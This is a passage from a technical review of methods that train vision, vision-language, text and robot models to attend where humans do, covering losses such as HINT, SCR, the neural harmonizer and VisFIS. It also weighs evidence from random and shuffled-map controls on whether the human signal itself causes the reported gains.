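"Inside" is the average of the human map within the region, and "outside" is its average over the rest of the photo. A region that averages 0.6 when the rest of the photo averages 0.2 scores 0.75. The network's own score for the region, αᵢ, is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to each number in the region's feature vector. Selvaraju and colleagues use the correct answer even when the network gives a different one, because it is unclear what evidence should support a wrong answer.

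The human scores lie between 0 and 1 and the network's have no limits, so the loss, called HINT, compares only their order:

HINT loss = Σ |αᵢ − αⱼ| + λ × task loss

The sum covers every pair of regions i and j that the network ranks in the opposite order from people. λ multiplies the task loss here, so a larger λ means less human influence. In an invented example, a photo has three regions:

| Region | Human score | Network's score |
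|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Hand | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Table | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The network wrongly ranks the hand above the banana, which adds 0.3 to the loss, and the table above the banana, which adds 0.1. It ranks the hand above the table, as people do, so that pair adds nothing. The ranking loss is 0.4, and it falls to zero once the order is right, even if the margins are narrow. Like the penalty of Ross and colleagues, it requires second derivatives, which reach every trainable layer, including the final ones that a loss on attention weights does not change.

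A network can also rely on the right region and still give the wrong answer. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) describes a model that was asked what a man was eating. It focused on the banana in his hand but answered "hot dog", which was a much more common answer in the training data. Their method, SCR, therefore includes a loss term for wrong answers as well as one for the right answer.

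SCR does not need a full human ranking. It starts with a set I of six regions that probably includes the most important one. Write S(a, i) for the sensitivity of answer a to region i, which is again a sum of gradients over the region's feature vector, and c for the correct answer. The influence loss is:

influence loss = min over i in I of Σⱼ max(S(c, j) − S(c, i), 0)

For each region in the set, the sum adds up the amounts by which regions j outside the set have more influence on the correct answer than that region does. The loss is the smallest of these totals. It is zero if at least one region in the set has at least as much influence as every region outside it.

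Let m be the region with that smallest total, such as the banana. Let B be the answers, up to five, that the model currently rates above the correct one. The self-critical loss is:

self-critical loss = Σ over a in B of w(a) × (S(a, m) − S(c, m))

This term is positive if the banana affects "hot dog" more than it affects "banana", and training reduces the difference. The weight w(a) measures how much an answer's meaning differs from the correct answer's, so "cattle" gets a small penalty when the answer is "cow". Once the model gives the correct answer the highest score, B is empty and the term disappears. Wu and Mooney train on the task loss first, then add the influence loss, and finally the self-critical loss, each with its own λ.

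They build the set I in three ways. They can take regions from the maps of Das and colleagues, match the nouns in people's written explanations to objects in the photo, or match just the nouns in the question and answer. The third way lets SCR run without any human attention data. It is also disputed whether either method works because of the human maps. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, got similar accuracy when they replaced the maps with random scores.

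Both methods sum the signed gradients for a region's feature vector, so large positive and negative values can cancel out. A region can then score near zero even though the answer depends heavily on it.

### The neural harmonizer

For the study of 84 image networks, Fel and colleagues also developed a training method called the neural harmonizer. It compares the network's maps with the ClickMe maps, pixel by pixel. Raw values are not comparable, because a click map contains probabilities and a gradient map can have any scale. The loss is:

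loss = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + task loss + λ₂ Σₖ θₖ²

Here, g is the network's gradient map and φ is the human map. Pᵢ is the version of a map at scale i, where P₁ is the original and each later version is a blurred, shrunken copy of the one before. The function z standardises a map by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The ⁺ replaces negative values with zero, which leaves only areas of above-average importance. The double bars measure the distance between the two results (the square root of the sum of squared differences), and the last term again penalises large parameters.

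The steps are easier to follow on a map of four pixels in a row, which a simple average of neighbouring pairs shrinks to two:

| Step | Network's map | Human map |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3, 10 | 0, 0, 4, 4 |
| Standardised | −0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 1.70 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| Positive part | 0, 0, 0, 1.70 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Original, shrunk to two pixels | 1.5, 6.5 | 0, 4 |
| Standardised, positive part | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

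At full size the distance is 1.22, because the network relies on one pixel and people marked two. At half size it is 0, because both rely on the right-hand side. Using several scales gives a network some credit for relying on the correct part of the animal, even if its gradients do not fall exactly where people clicked. Multiplying every gradient by 100 would not change the result.

Fel and colleagues trained on all the ImageNet training photos, but ClickMe covers only some of them. For photos without a human map, they used only the task loss.

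### Training the behaviour instead of the map

All the methods so far use numbers inside the model or gradients of its output. Another approach is to change the photo and train the model to respond as it would if it relied on the right parts. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combines both approaches for models that answer questions about photos. It uses the human scores to label each region important or unimportant, and hides regions by replacing every number in their feature vectors with −1.

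They describe three goals for the model's behaviour. Write f(x) for the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers.

**Sufficiency.** The model should answer correctly when it receives only the important regions:

sufficiency loss = −ln f(important regions only)[correct answer]

This resembles the sufficiency test of DeYoung and colleagues, but it is used for training, people supply the rationale, and the model learns to predict the correct answer instead of its original one.

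**Uncertainty.** The model should have no idea when it receives only the unimportant regions:

uncertainty loss = KL(U ‖ f(unimportant regions only))

U gives the same probability to every answer. If the model gives four possible answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss is 0.43. The loss is zero only when each answer has a probability of 0.25. An earlier method trained models towards any answer except the correct one, which would teach a model to be wrong where it should be unsure.

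**Invariance.** The answer should not change when unimportant regions come or go:

invariance loss = KL(f(important regions only) ‖ f(important regions + a random selection of the others))

These three losses require extra runs of the model, but no second derivatives. Ying and colleagues then add a map-matching term, which rewards the model's map ẽ for pointing in the same direction as the human map e:

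alignment loss = −cos(e, ẽ)

The cosine between the two maps is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they don't overlap. The model's map is a gradient map, though several deletion methods were also tried.

The full VisFIS loss is a weighted sum:

VisFIS loss = λ₁ task + λ₂ sufficiency + λ₃ uncertainty + λ₄ alignment + λ₅ map invariance

For the last term, Ying and colleagues used a penalty on the map instead of the behavioural invariance loss above, because it gave better results in tuning experiments. The penalty scales the map to a standard length and adds up the absolute values for the unimportant regions, which is close to the penalty of Ross and colleagues. VisFIS therefore combines two behavioural terms with two terms on a gradient map, and it still needs second derivatives.

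Like the deletion tests, behavioural training depends on how regions are hidden or changed. Ross and colleagues gave this as a reason to prefer gradients, which do not require deciding what a realistic change looks like. A photo with regions set to −1 is unlike anything the model will encounter in use. The model could learn to be unsure whenever the important regions are blank, yet still rely on the background in an ordinary photo.

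*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) proposes training a model against the most damaging changes to the irrelevant parts of a photo instead of random ones. One version searches for such a change in each photo, which is slow. Another calculates a guaranteed limit on how far any allowed change could move the output, but it works poorly for large networks. Both versions need people to mark the irrelevant parts of each photo, which takes a lot of work.

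### Updating only the attention layers

The methods above can change every trainable parameter, so they might damage what the network has already learned. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, tries to prevent this damage in a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet. In each of its 12 layers, a self-attention module mixes information between patches, and a feed-forward module then processes each patch separately. Knights updates only the self-attention modules, which contain about 32.7% of the parameters, and freezes everything else, including the final part that turns the network's summary of the photo into a label.

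The loss has no term for correct labels:

loss = distillation error + λ × KL divergence between the model's map and the human map

A frozen copy of the original network serves as a teacher. The distillation error is the mean squared difference between the teacher's and the trained network's summaries of the same photo. Knights gives both terms equal weight (λ = 1).

The model's map comes from attention rollout, which follows attention through all 12 layers. In each layer, the method averages the attention heads and adds a term for the information each patch carries forward unchanged. It then multiplies the results from all the layers to estimate how much each original patch contributed to the final summary. The human maps come from SALICON, a dataset that uses mouse movements as a substitute for eye tracking.

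Freezing the other modules is meant to change where the network attends without changing what it has already learned. This only partly works, because the self-attention modules also contain the parameters that determine what information each patch passes on. Training can change that information as well as the attention weights.

### The map or the function?

A loss on attention weights or attention rollout constrains only a map. Knights also constrains the output to stay the same. At the lowest possible loss, where the distillation error would be zero, the model would have a new map, but its frozen final part would give every training photo the same label as before.

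A gradient map is different because it describes the function from input to output, so changing the map means changing that function. How much the function has to change depends on the loss. The penalty of Ross and colleagues pushes sensitivity to irrelevant pixels towards zero. HINT, SCR and the harmonizer constrain only relative sensitivity, so a network can satisfy them and still respond strongly to snow, as long as it responds more strongly to the bear. Gradients also describe only the effect of tiny changes to the input, so a network with small gradients on the snow may still change its answer when the snow is replaced with grass.

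The sufficiency, uncertainty and behavioural invariance losses directly constrain how the model's output responds to large changes in the input. They don't constrain its gradient map, so a model could satisfy all three and still have a gradient map that looks nothing like a person's attention map.

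## Do the gains come from the human signal?

Several of these methods made models more accurate as well as more human-like. The human data may not have caused the accuracy gain, because adding any second loss changes how a network trains, and some changes help regardless of what the loss measures. Researchers can test this by repeating the training without the human content. A shuffled control pairs each photo with the human map of a different photo, and a random control replaces the map with noise. If the accuracy gain remains under these controls, the human content did not cause it.

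### Image recognition

Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) collected 472,946 ClickMe maps from 1,235 players for *Learning What and Where to Attend*. They added attention modules to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and trained the modules to match the maps. Attention modules learn how strongly to pass on each part of a layer's output. The table's middle column gives errors for networks trained only on the ClickMe photos. The right-hand column gives errors for networks trained on all of ImageNet, with click maps for about 16% of the photos.

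| Network | Error, ClickMe photos | Error, full ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 28.6% |
| With attention modules | 53.9% | 27.3% |
| With modules and boxes | 58.1% | 27.2% |
| With modules and click maps | 49.3% | 26.2% |

The click maps cut the error by 4.6 points on the smaller dataset and 1.1 on the larger one. On the smaller dataset, the modules alone made about twice as much difference as the maps.

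The boxes are the closest thing to a control. Each is a rectangle around the area that people clicked, so it keeps the rough location but loses the detail. Training on boxes made the network worse on the smaller dataset and had almost no effect on the larger one, so not just any extra map improves the network. But Linsley and colleagues chose λ by testing the detailed maps, which may have put the boxes at a disadvantage. They also report no training on shuffled maps.

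The neural harmonizer changed alignment much more. A vision transformer's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human ceiling, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%. Two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, also improved in both alignment and accuracy. A third, EfficientNetB0, became far more aligned but barely more accurate. Fel and colleagues don't report a run with shuffled or random maps either.

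The rise in alignment almost certainly required the real maps. A network trained on shuffled maps can learn little more than the average human map, because each map is unrelated to the photo it is paired with. Half of the 84 networks in the earlier comparison beat the average map, and the best reached only 38% of the ceiling, so the average map must score below 38%, and learning it could not have brought a network to 72.6%.

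The accuracy gain is harder to attribute. Fel and colleagues trained all the harmonized networks with one recipe, which included blending pairs of photos and softening the labels, but they took the ordinary networks ready-trained from other groups. Without the human maps, the recipe gave ResNet-50 and VGG16 only their published accuracy. They report no such check for the vision transformer, so some of its 4% gain may come from the recipe. Even for ResNet-50 and VGG16, the gain could be a side effect of constraining the gradients at all, and only a control with shuffled or random maps would rule that out.

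### Questions about photos

Researchers have tested the controls most thoroughly on models that answer questions about photos. Early attempts to supervise these models' attention produced only small gains. Qiao, Dong and Xu (2017), in *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*, trained a network to imitate maps of the regions that online workers had sharpened in blurred photos. They then used the network to generate maps for every question in the large VQA v2 dataset. Training a model's attention to match these maps raised its accuracy by 0.15 points.

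In VQA v2, the test questions resemble the training questions, so a model can do well by learning which answers are common. For about 40% of the questions that begin with "what sport", the answer is "tennis". A rearranged version, VQA-CP, makes this strategy fail by giving each type of question different common answers in training and in the test. For example, "tennis" might be the most common sport in training and "volleyball" in the test.

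Selvaraju and colleagues reported that HINT, their ranking loss, beat the previous best result on VQA-CP by 8 points, with human maps for only 6% of the training data. Their more detailed figures show slightly smaller gains. HINT scored 46.7%, 7 points above the same model without it and 5.6 above the best rival method for that model. They also found that applying the ranking loss to the model's attention weights instead of its gradients did not reduce the model's reliance on common answers.

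Wu and Mooney's method, SCR, did better still. It scored 49.5% with regions from people's written explanations, 49.1% with regions from human attention maps, and 48.5% with regions from only the nouns in the question and answer. The human explanations and maps therefore each added at most one percentage point over the nouns alone.

### Random maps worked as well

Shrestha and colleagues retrained both methods with the human content removed. In one version, they subtracted each human importance score from 1, which rewarded the model for relying on regions people had ignored. In another, they gave every region a random score, and in a third, they drew new random scores on every pass through the data. All figures are averages over five runs.

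| Training | VQA-CP, training questions | VQA-CP, test questions | VQA v2, validation questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, inverted | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| HINT, new random scores each pass | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, inverted | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
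| SCR, random | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| SCR, new random scores each pass | 69.6 | 49.2 | 61.5 |
| Penalty without maps | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

Human maps contributed nothing measurable to the 8-point gain on the VQA-CP test. The choice of scores changed the result by at most 0.2 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

The human maps did have some effect on the model. The three HINT controls matched one another on whether they answered correctly for 94 to 97% of test questions, but matched the version trained with human maps for only 90 to 92%. Human maps also made correct answers more likely to depend on a relevant region. Even so, the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. The maps therefore made the model rely slightly more on what people use, but this did not improve accuracy.

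### Why forgetting helps

All the methods in the table cut accuracy on the VQA-CP training questions by 6 to 14 points. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by regularisation, meaning any change to training that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Here, the model had learned to link each type of question to its most common answer.

Weakening the link between a question's words and its common answers can improve accuracy even if the model uses the photo no better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the words "what sport" add 2 to the score for "tennis", and a photo of a volleyball match adds 1.5 to the score for "volleyball". The model answers "tennis". If further training halves the effect of the words but not of the photo, "volleyball" wins by 1.5 to 1, though the model has learned nothing new about volleyball. The same change does harm on VQA v2,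 where the answers that are common in training are also common in testing, because the model may no longer answer correctly when shown a blurry photo of a tennis match. The methods all lost about 2 to 5 points on VQA v2.

Shrestha and colleagues tested this explanation with a penalty that uses no maps:

loss = BCE(p, y) + BCE(p, 0)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for scores between 0 and 1. Here p is the model's score for an answer, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term treats every answer as wrong, including the right one. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the dataset gave 48.9%, more than HINT achieved with human maps.

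The derivatives suggest why such a crude penalty can help. For each answer, training moves the model's raw score (before it is squeezed between 0 and 1) in proportion to y − 2p, where y is the target and p is the score after squeezing. For a right answer (y = 1) with a score of 0.9, this is −0.8, so training makes the model less confident in something it got right. With a score of 0.2, it is 0.6, so the score still rises. In a model that relies on the question, the answers with very high scores are probably the common ones, so their scores are pushed down the most.

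However, a model that minimised this loss perfectly would halve all its scores without changing its top answer. The gain must therefore depend on the imperfect way a real network responds to the penalty. The experiments support the idea that the model forgets common answers, but they don't trace the forgetting inside the network.

These results undermine the evidence for HINT and SCR, but they don't show that human maps are useless. The problem is partly VQA-CP itself, since a model can score higher on it by getting worse at its training task. Shrestha and colleagues recommend also reporting accuracy on the training data, because a model that had learned to use the photo should improve on both.

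### A method that needs the right maps

Ying and colleagues designed their tests of VisFIS with this criticism in mind. They rearranged three datasets in the same way as VQA-CP, but tested accuracy both in and out of distribution. Their baselines included random maps and a method that hides random regions during training without using any maps. Each cell gives in-distribution accuracy, then out-of-distribution accuracy.

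| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71.4 / 36.8 | 51.8 / 31.8 | 37.5 / 28.8 |
| Random hiding, no maps | 71.7 / 39.1 | 51.6 / 31.7 | 38.0 / 29.3 |
| HINT's approach | 71.3 / 38.0 | 51.4 / 32.0 | 36.9 / 27.4 |
| SCR's approach | 71.5 / 37.3 | 51.5 / 31.6 | 37.2 / 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 72.8 / 43.8 | 54.8 / 34.9 | 38.8 / 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random maps | 69.7 / 33.3 | 49.8 / 29.9 | 37.2 / 27.5 |

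VisFIS beat every alternative on both tests for all three datasets. These gains cannot come from the model forgetting the common answers, because that would lower its in-distribution accuracy. When trained with random maps, VisFIS did worse than a model trained only on answers, so the content of the maps matters.

The gap between real and random maps exaggerates how much real maps help, because random maps make the model worse. On CLEVR-XAI, the gap is 10.5 points out-of-distribution. One likely reason for the harm is the uncertainty loss, which with random maps trains the model to be unsure even when it can see the regions that contain the answer. Random hiding, which needs no maps, is a fairer comparison. VisFIS beat random hiding by 4.7 points and training on answers only by 7.0, so random hiding accounts for the other 2.3 points.

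HINT and SCR did not show their earlier gains in these tests. This may be because Ying and colleagues selected models using questions distributed like the training questions. A model that had only forgotten the common answers would have scored worse on those and lost out. The form of the loss may matter as well. On CLEVR-XAI, rewarding the cosine match between the two maps, with none of VisFIS's other terms, raised out-of-distribution accuracy to 41.6%, compared with 38.0% for HINT's ranking loss on the same maps. (The later analysis by Ying and colleagues, of when matching human maps goes with correct answers, also turns on whether the model's map is faithful.)

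The size of the benefit depends on how the data is split and which model is used. On three other random splits of CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS beat answer-only training by 2.4 to 3.4 points in out-of-distribution accuracy, less than half of the 7.0 in the main experiment. The main experiments use UpDn, a model that HINT and SCR also used. With LXMERT, a stronger model pretrained on many images and texts, VisFIS raised out-of-distribution accuracy on CLEVR-XAI only from 73.8% to 74.8%, and HINT's approach reached 74.6%. Both models are far smaller than current vision-language models, which may have less to gain.

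### Are the maps human attention?

Most of the evidence for VisFIS comes from two datasets, CLEVR-XAI and GQA, for which nobody recorded where people looked or what they thought was important. CLEVR-XAI consists of computer-generated scenes, and software produces its maps from an exact record of which objects each question is about. GQA uses real photos. Its maps combine information from the program that generated each question, which identifies the objects needed to answer it, with existing annotations of where objects are in the photo.

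Only VQA-HAT uses human attention, recorded as the regions that online workers sharpened. VisFIS beat the best method without maps by 1.9 points there, compared with 3.1 on GQA and 4.7 on CLEVR-XAI. The gain on VQA-HAT is statistically significant, and it disappeared when random maps replaced the human ones, so the human maps seem to have contained useful information.

The smaller gain has several possible causes. VQA-HAT had 36,000 training questions, while the other two had 83,000 and 101,000. Human maps are also noisier than computed ones, and workers may sharpen regions that turn out not to matter. The results are consistent with the view that models benefit from correct information about which regions matter, and that human attention is a rough substitute for it. A direct test would need both human and computed maps for the same questions.

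### Can the tests detect what a model relies on?

The feature vectors that these models use in place of pixels can be wrong. Suppose a man is holding a banana, but the vector for that region describes something else. A human map then rewards the model for relying on a vector that doesn't contain the evidence the person saw. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that supervision methods can work much better when researchers correct this mismatch. Faulty features may be one reason human maps did no better than random ones for HINT, but they don't explain why random maps produced a gain of 8 points.

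The tests have another weakness, because changing which answers are common removes one shortcut but evidently leaves others. In a second paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz measured whether models' answers depended on the relevant image regions in several of the out-of-distribution tests that such studies use. On one built from GQA, UpDn answered 44.6% correctly, but two-thirds of those correct answers did not depend properly on the relevant regions. The share was about the same for LXMERT, which answered 53.5% correctly.

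The opposite also happened on 8.5% of the questions, where UpDn relied on the relevant regions but still gave the wrong answer. Reich and Schultz argue that a correct answer should require both the right evidence and correct reasoning from it, so a model's accuracy and its use of the photo can each improve without the other.

This makes accuracy on such tests a weak measure of what a model relies on. The problem is smaller when comparing VisFIS with real maps to VisFIS with random maps, because both versions had the same test and the same shortcuts available. The real maps improved the answers, even if some of the improvement did not come from attending to the right place.

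### A shuffled control for gaze-like maps

More recently, Knights tuned a vision transformer's attention to match SALICON maps and did include a shuffled control. The control's 10,000 maps are each paired with the wrong photo, so they preserve general tendencies, such as a preference for the centre, but nothing specific to the photo.

The network with the correct maps matched people better than the original and the control on all five similarity measures. Knights also tested for three human tendencies that were not part of the loss: attending more to people and animals than to things, attending more to small objects than to large ones, and concentrating attention in a few places. The first two rows below give differences in attention per unit of area. The last row gives the map's entropy in bits, which is higher when attention is more spread out.

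| Tendency | People | Original network | Shuffled maps | Correct maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and animals over things | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Small objects over large ones | 0.030 | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 |
| Spread of attention | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

The correct maps moved the network towards people in every row, and its preference for large objects became a preference for small ones. But shuffled maps produced about a quarter to a half of each change, possibly because people concentrate their attention whatever the photo and photographers tend to put people and animals near the centre. Without the shuffled maps as a control, all of the change would have seemed to come from human judgement about particular photos. Even with the correct maps, the network stayed much closer to the original network than to people on two of the three measures.

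Tuning did not change accuracy. Knights reports Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The ImageNet results were 222 times more probable if tuning made no difference to accuracy than if it made one. The factor was 243 for photos with added noise, blur or other damage, and 89 for ObjectNet, a collection that varies the background and viewpoint of objects. More human-like attention therefore didn't reduce accuracy, but it also didn't improve it on out-of-distribution photos, where supporters of this training most expect a gain.

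Both halves of that result are to be expected. The distillation loss kept the network's output close to the original. SALICON may also be the wrong kind of human data for recognising objects, because it records what draws people's attention when they have no task. Linsley and colleagues had tested this by showing people only parts of photos for 400 milliseconds and asking whether they contained an animal. People performed at their best with 6% of the pixels when ClickMe players had chosen the regions, but needed the whole photo when the regions came from SALICON.

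Similar training made ResNet-50 both less accurate and less human-like. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and its correlation with the human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Knights suggests that convolutional networks lack a separate attention mechanism that training can adjust without damaging what the network has learned. But the procedure also used a different map, Grad-CAM, which combines a layer's activity with gradients, and it updated the whole last block of layers. Since the training failed to produce human-like maps, the drop in accuracy doesn't show how human-like attention would affect accuracy.

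The convolutional design can't be the whole explanation either, because the harmonizer made a ResNet-50 both more human-like and more accurate. What the loss acts on may matter more. When Linsley and colleagues trained the internal activity of a ResNet-50 to match click maps, without attention modules, its similarity to people also fell, from 44% to 31% of their human ceiling. The harmonizer instead acts on gradients with respect to the pixels. The choice of map also matters for the vision transformer. When measured by attention rollout, as Knights did, the harmonized version correlated with ClickMe maps at 0.38 and the ordinary one at 0.39, despite the large difference between their gradient maps.

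## Does it help with text, medical images and robots?

Researchers also report gains from training text classifiers, models that describe video, and robots to attend where humans do. Some of the gains are large, but the controls are weaker than in the work on answering questions about photos. None of the main experiments below repeated the training with random or shuffled human attention maps.

### Highlighted words

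The simplest method for text rewards a classifier for putting attention weight on the words people highlighted. Kamp and colleagues tried it on 14 tasks from six datasets, using four small language models of 110 to 160 million parameters. They trained each model three times with the highlights and three times without, and compared F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms. Highlights raised the average score on 6 to 8 of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. If highlights made no difference, scores would still rise on about half the tasks by chance. However, most of BERT's gains, though usually small, held up across runs.

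BERT's best result came from a dataset for detecting whether a sentence contains an argument about a topic, such as the minimum wage. Classifiers tend to learn a topic's vocabulary, which doesn't help with other topics. On topics missing from the training data, highlights raised BERT's score by 14%, from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to the 0.81 it reached on familiar topics without highlights. The other three models' scores fell by 3 to 7%, though this was within the variation between runs. Two of those models can attend only to earlier words in a sentence, which might make highlights harder to use, but the third, ModernBERT, reads in both directions like BERT.

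ModernBERT had the largest gain, 22% on a hate-speech dataset. But its score rose only from 0.50 to 0.61, and BERT scored 0.66 on the same data without any highlights. Kamp and colleagues did little tuning, so the highlights may mostly have made up for a badly trained starting model.

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) had reported better results in *ER-TEST*. They trained a language model on short film reviews and tested it on other kinds of review. The table gives accuracy for one of their better methods, which compares the highlights with a gradient map.

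| Training | Short film reviews | Products | Restaurants | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| With highlights | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| With word lists | 94.5 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 95.8 |

Highlights made no difference on reviews like those in training but helped on all three other kinds. The size of the gain on long film reviews is uncertain, because the accuracy of the model trained only on labels had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across three runs. The method also mattered a great deal. Joshi and colleagues tried 18 combinations of attribution map and mismatch measure, and one reduced accuracy on long film reviews to 74.7%.

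The word lists are the closest thing to a control. They are ready-made dictionaries of sentiment words, and the training treats any listed word as important wherever it appears. They worked about as well as the highlights, so the gain on new kinds of review did not depend on anyone's judgement about a particular text. Kamp and colleagues' account of how the highlights were made makes this less surprising. People rated the sentiment of every phrase in these reviews, and a procedure then picked out the phrases that carried it. The lists did worse on artificial sentences that test specific abilities, such as handling negation, where only one of the models trained on them had a lower average failure rate than the model trained on labels alone.

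Eye tracking seems to have helped less with text. Kamp and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Kozlova and colleagues used readers' gaze to train models to identify what a pronoun refers to. Most of the models did not improve. One reason may be that rare words draw readers' gaze.

### The price of plausibility

Even when highlights do not improve accuracy, they might make a classifier's explanations more plausible, and Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, measured what that costs. Their method shows the classifier the highlighted words alone, then two random selections of words from the same text. Write g for the classifier's raw score for the correct label:

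highlight loss = −ln( e^g(highlights) / Σ e^g(selection) )

The sum covers all three selections, including the real highlights. If the highlights score 2 and each random selection scores 0, the loss is 0.24. If all three score the same, it is 1.10. The total loss is a weighted average of this loss and the ordinary task loss. Resck and colleagues trained about 30 versions of each classifier, varying the weighting, then chose one that seemed to offer a good compromise.

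Each cell in the table gives the chosen version's change in accuracy, then its change in plausibility, both in percentage points relative to ordinary training. Plausibility measures how well LIME's explanations pick out the highlighted words.

| Classifier | Hate speech | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.8 / +1.1 | −0.3 / +0.5 | +0.1 / +1.3 |
| BERT-Mini | −0.8 / +2.5 | +0.3 / +0.4 | +0.4 / +0.6 |
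| Weighted word counts | −9.4 / +7.0 | +0.6 / +0.9 | +0.2 / +0.4 |

Accuracy and plausibility rose together in five of the nine cases. Where there was a trade-off, the two language models lost little accuracy, while the classifier based on word counts lost a lot. These figures are probably too favorable, because Resck and colleagues picked the versions using their test results. They also trained only the final layer of each language model. Training the whole network could change both accuracy and plausibility more.

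### Gaze and medical images

Medicine seems a natural use for gaze data because doctors' time makes labels expensive, and an eye tracker could record radiologists while they do their normal work. *Improving Sample Complexity with Observational Supervision* (Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019) had this motivation, but tested the idea on everyday photos of things like cows and aeroplanes, for which gaze data already existed. It reported that gaze can reduce the number of labelled images needed by as much as 50%, and left medical images to future work.

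They trained a small convolutional network to sort the photos into ten classes, penalizing differences between its attribution map and the gaze of five people. The scores below are areas under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a photo from the right class above one from another class.

| Training photos | Labels only | With gaze |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2,000 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
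| 4,000 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The 50% figure comes from comparing 2,000 photos with gaze, which gave 0.85, to 4,000 without, which gave 0.86. With 8,000 photos, gaze made no difference. The dataset has only 6,270 photos, so the 8,000 include repeats from the rarer classes. The experiment had no control with shuffled gaze, so some of the gain may come from a general preference for the centre of the photo.

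Saab and colleagues also found that gaze helped most with the classes where the ordinary network scored lowest, which would be encouraging for radiology. Across the ten classes, the correlation between the ordinary network's score and the gain from using gaze was −0.85. Some of this correlation comes from how the gain is calculated. The gain is the new score minus the old one, so a class where the ordinary network did badly by chance will also show a large gain. Easy classes also have less room to improve.

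Gaze may be less useful on scans than on photos. A person viewing a photo of a cow can look straight at the cow, but a radiologist has to look at a lot of healthy tissue to rule out disease. A gaze map of a scan therefore mixes the evidence for a diagnosis with places the radiologist checked and dismissed, and places where they looked at something without noticing it, as in the gorilla experiment.

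### First-person video

In first-person video, the gaze belongs to the person carrying out the action. People usually look at an object before they reach for it, so their gaze contains information about what will happen next. In *Gaze-VLM*, Pani and Yang used about 33 hours of video from 80 people who wore cameras and eye trackers. They trained five vision-language models to describe what the wearer was doing or would do in the next two seconds.

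The loss changed where the models attended. The share of the ten most-attended patches that fell within the human gaze area rose from 42% to 68%. Pani and Yang also scored the models' descriptions from 0 to 1 by how close they were in meaning to a reference description. Scores rose by 0.089 to 0.105 for future actions and by 0.049 to 0.069 for current ones, and the gains were only slightly smaller on a separate set of cooking videos. The descriptions also seemed to contain less invented content. An evaluator who did not know which model had written each description found invented content in 41 of 200 from the ordinary model and 28 of 200 from the gaze-trained one, a difference small enough that chance may explain part of it.

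Pani and Yang tested several other explanations with one of the models, OpenFlamingo, on future actions:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.653 |
| Extra attention layers, no gaze | 0.670 |
| Gaze drawn on the video frames | 0.687 |
| Gaze coordinates given as text | 0.702 |
| Gaze as a target for attention | 0.751 |

The extra layers account for less than a fifth of the gain, so most of it comes from the gaze loss. But these comparisons do not show that the model needs the right gaze for each clip. A head-mounted camera turns with the wearer, so a fixed map centred on the frame might provide some of the same benefit. The reference descriptions may also favour a model trained on gaze. They were written by GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model. In a small check, evaluators judged that 74% of them accurately described what the wearer was looking at. A model that attends to what the wearer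 was looking at is more likely to mention it, which improves its score even if another description would have been equally good.

### Robots

Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, applied a similar loss to models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Robot datasets rarely include eye tracking, so they trained the models on gaze predicted by a second network, itself trained on first-person video, rather than on recorded human gaze. To check the predictions, they recorded where people looked while watching videos of the simulated tasks, and the two matched fairly well.

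After training, the ten patches with the most attention contained 51% of the predicted gaze, up from 19%. The video study used a different measure, so the two increases are not comparable. On four sets of simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. A second model, OpenVLA, improved from 68.5% to 74.2%. A physical robot's success rate rose from 32% to 44% at putting a cube on a plate, from 64% to 72% at putting a cup in a container, and from 30% to 40% at doing this with several cups.

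Results varied a lot between tasks. In one set of ten tasks, where the robot has to pick up an object from different places, average success rose from 85.9% to 95.5%. Success rose on four of the tasks, stayed the same on four and fell on two. About half of the total gain came from the task with the object next to a plate, where success rose from 50% to 100%.

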